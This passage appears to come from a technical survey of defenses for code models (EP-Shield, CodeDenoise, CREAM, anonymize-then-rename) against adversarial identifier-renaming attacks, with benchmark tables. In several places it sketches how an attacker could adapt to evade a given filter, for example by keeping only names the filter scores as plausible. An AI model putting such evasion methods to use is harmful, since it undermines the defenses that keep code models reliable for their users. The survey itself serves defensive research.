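| Clone detection | 89.32% | 96.73% | 98.81% | 6.07% |
| Vulnerability detection | 92.22% | 98.23% | 95.93% | 3.91% |
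| Code summarization | 74.74% | 92.02% | 91.08% | 9.47% |

EP-Shield also did well against an attack it hadn't been trained on, repairing 87% to 99.5% of the programs in vulnerability detection, depending on the attacked model. It did worse when the task was to identify a program's author, repairing 69% to 77% of the programs. New names may remove some of the evidence of who wrote the program.

These rates seem to measure only the repair, which happens only if the filter first catches the program. In code summarization, GPT-4 gave a score above 2 to 24% of ALERT's successful attacks on CodeBERT and to 43% of those by Beam-Attack, another method that chooses names to suit the context. A filter with the same scores would pass those programs on unchanged, so the whole system could repair at most 57% of Beam-Attack's successful attacks. Treating a score of 3 as suspicious too would catch more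 attacks but would also flag 17% of the clean functions. GPT-4 could also compare each program with the original when scoring it, which a filter in use couldn't do.

The more basic problem is that all the attacked programs were designed to fool a model without EP-Shield. An attacker who knows about the filter can run it on every candidate and keep only names that score at least 3. Attacks are already moving towards plausible names. For example, *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes one that favours substitutes spelled much like the original names.

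**CodeDenoise** looks for suspicious names in a different way, by testing how the model responds to changes. Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*, designed it to correct ordinary mistakes, not to stop attacks. It works in three steps:

1. It makes several copies of the program and randomly renames a few identifiers in each. If the model's most common answer for the copies differs from its answer for the original, CodeDenoise treats the original answer as probably wrong.
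2. It uses the model's attention weights to find the name that contributed most to that answer.
3. It hides this name, and a second model predicts a replacement from the surrounding code.

One classifier mistook a bubble sort for a selection sort because of a variable called `a1_selection`. When CodeDenoise renamed the variable to `count`, the classifier classified the program correctly. None of 20 randomly chosen names corrected the error, so the choice of replacement evidently matters.

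Across 18 fine-tuned models, CodeDenoise corrected 21.91% of the wrong answers, compared with 9.55% for further fine-tuning. It took about half a second per program and didn't require retraining the model it protected. But the other names stay in place while the second model generates a replacement, so they can influence the result. An attacker could also look for names that cause a wrong answer that stays the same after a few random renamings, and CodeDenoise would then leave the program unchanged.

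### CREAM

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) keep all the names but try to subtract their misleading effect. In their example, a model correctly names a function `sort`, but renaming the variable `arr` to `f` makes it predict `open`, probably because `f` often stands for a file in functions called `open`.

Gao and colleagues' method, CREAM, treats this as a problem of cause and effect. A name can influence the model's answer directly, as when `f` alone suggests `open`, or in combination with the rest of the code. They regard the direct effect as misleading and the combined effect as helpful. They estimate the direct effect counterfactually, by asking what the model would predict if it had only the names.

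CREAM runs the same network three times, and each run gives every possible answer a score. The network receives the code without its names in one run ($Z_f$), the whole code in another ($Z_k$), and only the names in the third ($Z_t$). During most of the training, CREAM averages the three scores, and it also trains the network to answer from the code without names and from the names alone. At test time, it removes a share $\alpha$ of the names-only score:

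$$Z = Z_f + Z_k + (1-\alpha)\,Z_t$$

Suppose the three runs score `sort` at 3, 2 and 0, and `open` at 1, 3 and 2. Without the subtraction, `open` has the higher total, 6 to 5. With $\alpha=0.6$, the last score for `open` falls from 2 to 0.8, and `sort` has the higher total, 5 to 4.8.

Only $Z_f$ is certain to stay the same when someone renames the variables. Even with $\alpha=1$, which removes the names-only score, $Z_k$ still depends on the names, so CREAM does not guarantee immunity to renaming. Gao and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.8.

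CREAM was tested on code with its original names and on code in which each name had been replaced with a random one from the same dataset. The function-naming scores are averages over six programming languages.

| Task and model | Original names | Original names, CREAM | Random names | Random names, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function naming, CodeBERT (F1) | 40.81 | 40.49 | 17.91 | 26.08 |
| Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT (accuracy) | 63.47 | 64.05 | 57.24 | 62.01 |
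| Code classification, CodeBERT (accuracy) | 97.96 | 98.28 | 95.76 | 97.56 |
| Code classification, TBCNN (accuracy) | 96.76 | 97.00 | 68.45 | 83.08 |

CREAM clearly helps when names are random but makes little difference when code keeps its original names. The small gains on original code could be noise, since Gao and colleagues report the best of three runs. CREAM also roughly halved the success rate of a real attack, ALERT, against CodeBERT, from 53.97% to 24.62% in vulnerability detection and from 46.43% to 20.77% in code classification.

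Much of the improvement seems to come from training the network on code without names. On PHP functions with random names, CREAM raised CodeBERT's F1 from 23.43 to 35.80. Without the counterfactual subtraction, CREAM reached 31.26, keeping almost two thirds of the gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simpler ways of combining several predictions might also work.

Plain placeholders may even do better than CREAM on renamed code. In another of their tests, replacing all names with placeholders lowered the F1 for function naming by 13% in Java and 30% in Python. With CREAM, random names lowered F1 by 16% to 23% in Java and by 76% to 82% in Python, depending on the model. The comparison is rough because the placeholder figures may come from a different model.

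### Proposing new names from anonymized code

All these defenses fail the test because the old names still affect what the model does. An alternative is to anonymize the program first and then have a second model, the renamer, propose new names from the anonymized code alone. If $r$ is the renamer and $f$ the model that performs the task, then

$$c(g(x))=c(x)\;\Rightarrow\; r(c(g(x)))=r(c(x))$$
$$\Rightarrow\; f(r(c(g(x))))=f(r(c(x)))$$

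The renamer has to be deterministic, because otherwise an attacker could keep resubmitting the same program, as with random placeholders. Setting a language model to always choose the most probable next token mostly solves this, but rounding can still vary between runs. A developer can keep the names fixed by storing them for each canonical form and reusing them. If the renamer reads other files for context, the anonymizer has to process those files too.

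Nobody seems to have tested this combination as a defense against renaming attacks, so its benefits are only inferred. CodeDenoise comes closest, but its second model still receives most of the original names.

The main attraction is that the task model would receive code that looks ordinary, which could reduce the distribution shift without any retraining. A capable renamer might also recognize an algorithm that a weaker task model would miss, and express it in a name. But it can't recover facts that only the old names contained. If the anonymizer has replaced the string in `price_drop` as well, a good renamer might produce this:

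```python
def clamped_difference(first, second):
    difference = first - second
    if difference < 0:
        difference = 0
    print("STR", difference)
    return difference
```

These names are accurate, but they don't reveal that the function is about prices.

For bug detection, a good guess at the original names can even do harm by hiding the bug. With placeholders, the correct and faulty versions of `shrink` both return `resize_image(VAR2, VAR1)`. Since `resize_image` expects a width and then a height, a sensible renamer would call `VAR2` the width and `VAR1` the height, and the call would look correct in both versions.

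A renamer could also strengthen attacks that don't rely on names. If an attacker adds a misleading string such as `"tax due"`, the false hint stays in one place with plain placeholders, but a renamer might spread it to every variable in the function. An unused variable or a rewritten loop might also change the proposed names. The anonymizer should therefore remove comments and replace strings before the renamer receives the code.

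### How well language models recover names

The value of this approach depends on how good the new names are. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 51 recent Java projects. Three obfuscation tools replaced the names of classes, methods and fields with short, meaningless ones such as `a`. Three language models then proposed new names, given either a single method or the method together with its whole class, its callers and the methods it calls.

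The table gives the percentage of names that match the original exactly, and the ROUGE-L score for the words within each name.

| Model | Exact, method alone | Exact, more context | ROUGE-L, method alone | ROUGE-L, more context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.86 | 16.42 | 24.84 | 34.61 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.67 | 8.42 | 17.79 | 22.45 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.63 | 6.46 | 16.31 | 17.95 |

The best model missed the original name about five times out of six. Field names were the easiest to recover. When a search tool supplied related code from the same project, DeepSeek produced an exact match for 32.93% of field names, compared with 10.43% of method names and 13.26% of class names.

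An exact match is a stricter standard than a defense needs. In one example, Qwen correctly renamed `g` to `isReadable` but named another method `getResource` instead of the original `getURL`. A model that summarizes or classifies the code might do just as well with either name. Queyrut and colleagues also compared names by meaning, and DeepSeek's best score was 60.44 out of 100. An older tool with no exact matches scored 44.60, so DeepSeek's score is less impressive than it looks.

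Several differences make it hard to apply these results to a defense:

- The study didn't score local variables and parameters, which an anonymizer would also replace. One of the obfuscation tools left the names of local variables in the code, which probably helped the models.
- DeepSeek may have seen some of the projects in training, since the researchers couldn't rule this out as they could for most of OLMo's data.
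- The researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, so a model that reasons before it answers might do better.

The test of DOBF, an older and much smaller network, comes closer to full anonymization because it also replaces local names with placeholders such as `VAR_0`. DOBF returns one new name for each placeholder, which is the format a defense would need, but it recovered only 1.07% of the names exactly. The low score could be due to the missing local names, the weaker model, or both.

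A defense that anonymizes code can record which names it replaced, whereas someone trying to understand obfuscated code must first find the meaningless names. This would be an advantage, because Qwen and OLMo lost about half of their exact matches when they had to find the meaningless names themselves before replacing them.

Longer methods were harder. With the additional context, DeepSeek's score for meaning fell from 61 for methods with eight fields to 49 for those with 32, though few methods had that many. Qwen, which ran with deterministic settings, took 1.3 to 2 seconds per method. DeepSeek took 9 to 31 seconds through its online service, which would be slow for scanning a large project.

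These results don't show whether new names would be better than placeholders. Many of the proposed names were probably reasonable, but some would have been wrong, and misleading names usually harm summaries and searches more than placeholders do. A direct test would compare the same task model's accuracy on each program with the new names and with placeholders.

### Why the old names have to go first

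A language model that is shown the original code and asked to correct any bad names can still leave some unchanged. When Guzmán Lorenzo had Claude Opus 4.6 deobfuscate JavaScript, the model left wrong names in place even after a warning that someone might have planted them.

The model sometimes kept even implausible names. In the physics simulation, it kept `combustion` as the name for repulsion in all five runs. In a second program, which finds the shortest path between two points, it kept `invoice` as the name for a distance estimate, again in all five runs. It did correct the names when they had all been replaced with engineering terms, perhaps because names that consistently come from another field are easier to notice.

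Asking for an implementation from scratch worked much better. The wrong name `attraction` survived in one of five runs, compared with five of five before, and the false names in the path-finding program disappeared. But the new implementation may differ from the original program, which makes it unsuitable for finding bugs. The model also still reads the old names, so the next attempt may not remove them.

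This case study covered only two programs, mostly with one model, and that model did correct wrong names in code that wasn't obfuscated. Even so, its results agree with those Shen and colleagues got when they asked older models to anonymize code themselves. The renamer can't copy `combustion` if the anonymizer has already removed it.

The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Guarantee against renaming | Retraining needed | Names the task model receives |
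|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered placeholders for every binding | yes | no, but it usually improves accuracy | external names only |
| Frequent names kept, rare ones numbered | no | yes | frequent and external names |
| Outlier detection | no | no | all except at most one |
| CodeDenoise | no | only for the model that proposes names | all except those it replaces |
| EP-Shield | no | only for the model that judges and repairs | all, unless the filter flags the program |
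| CREAM | no | yes | all |
| Anonymize, then propose new names (untested) | yes, if the renamer is deterministic | no | external names and the proposed ones |
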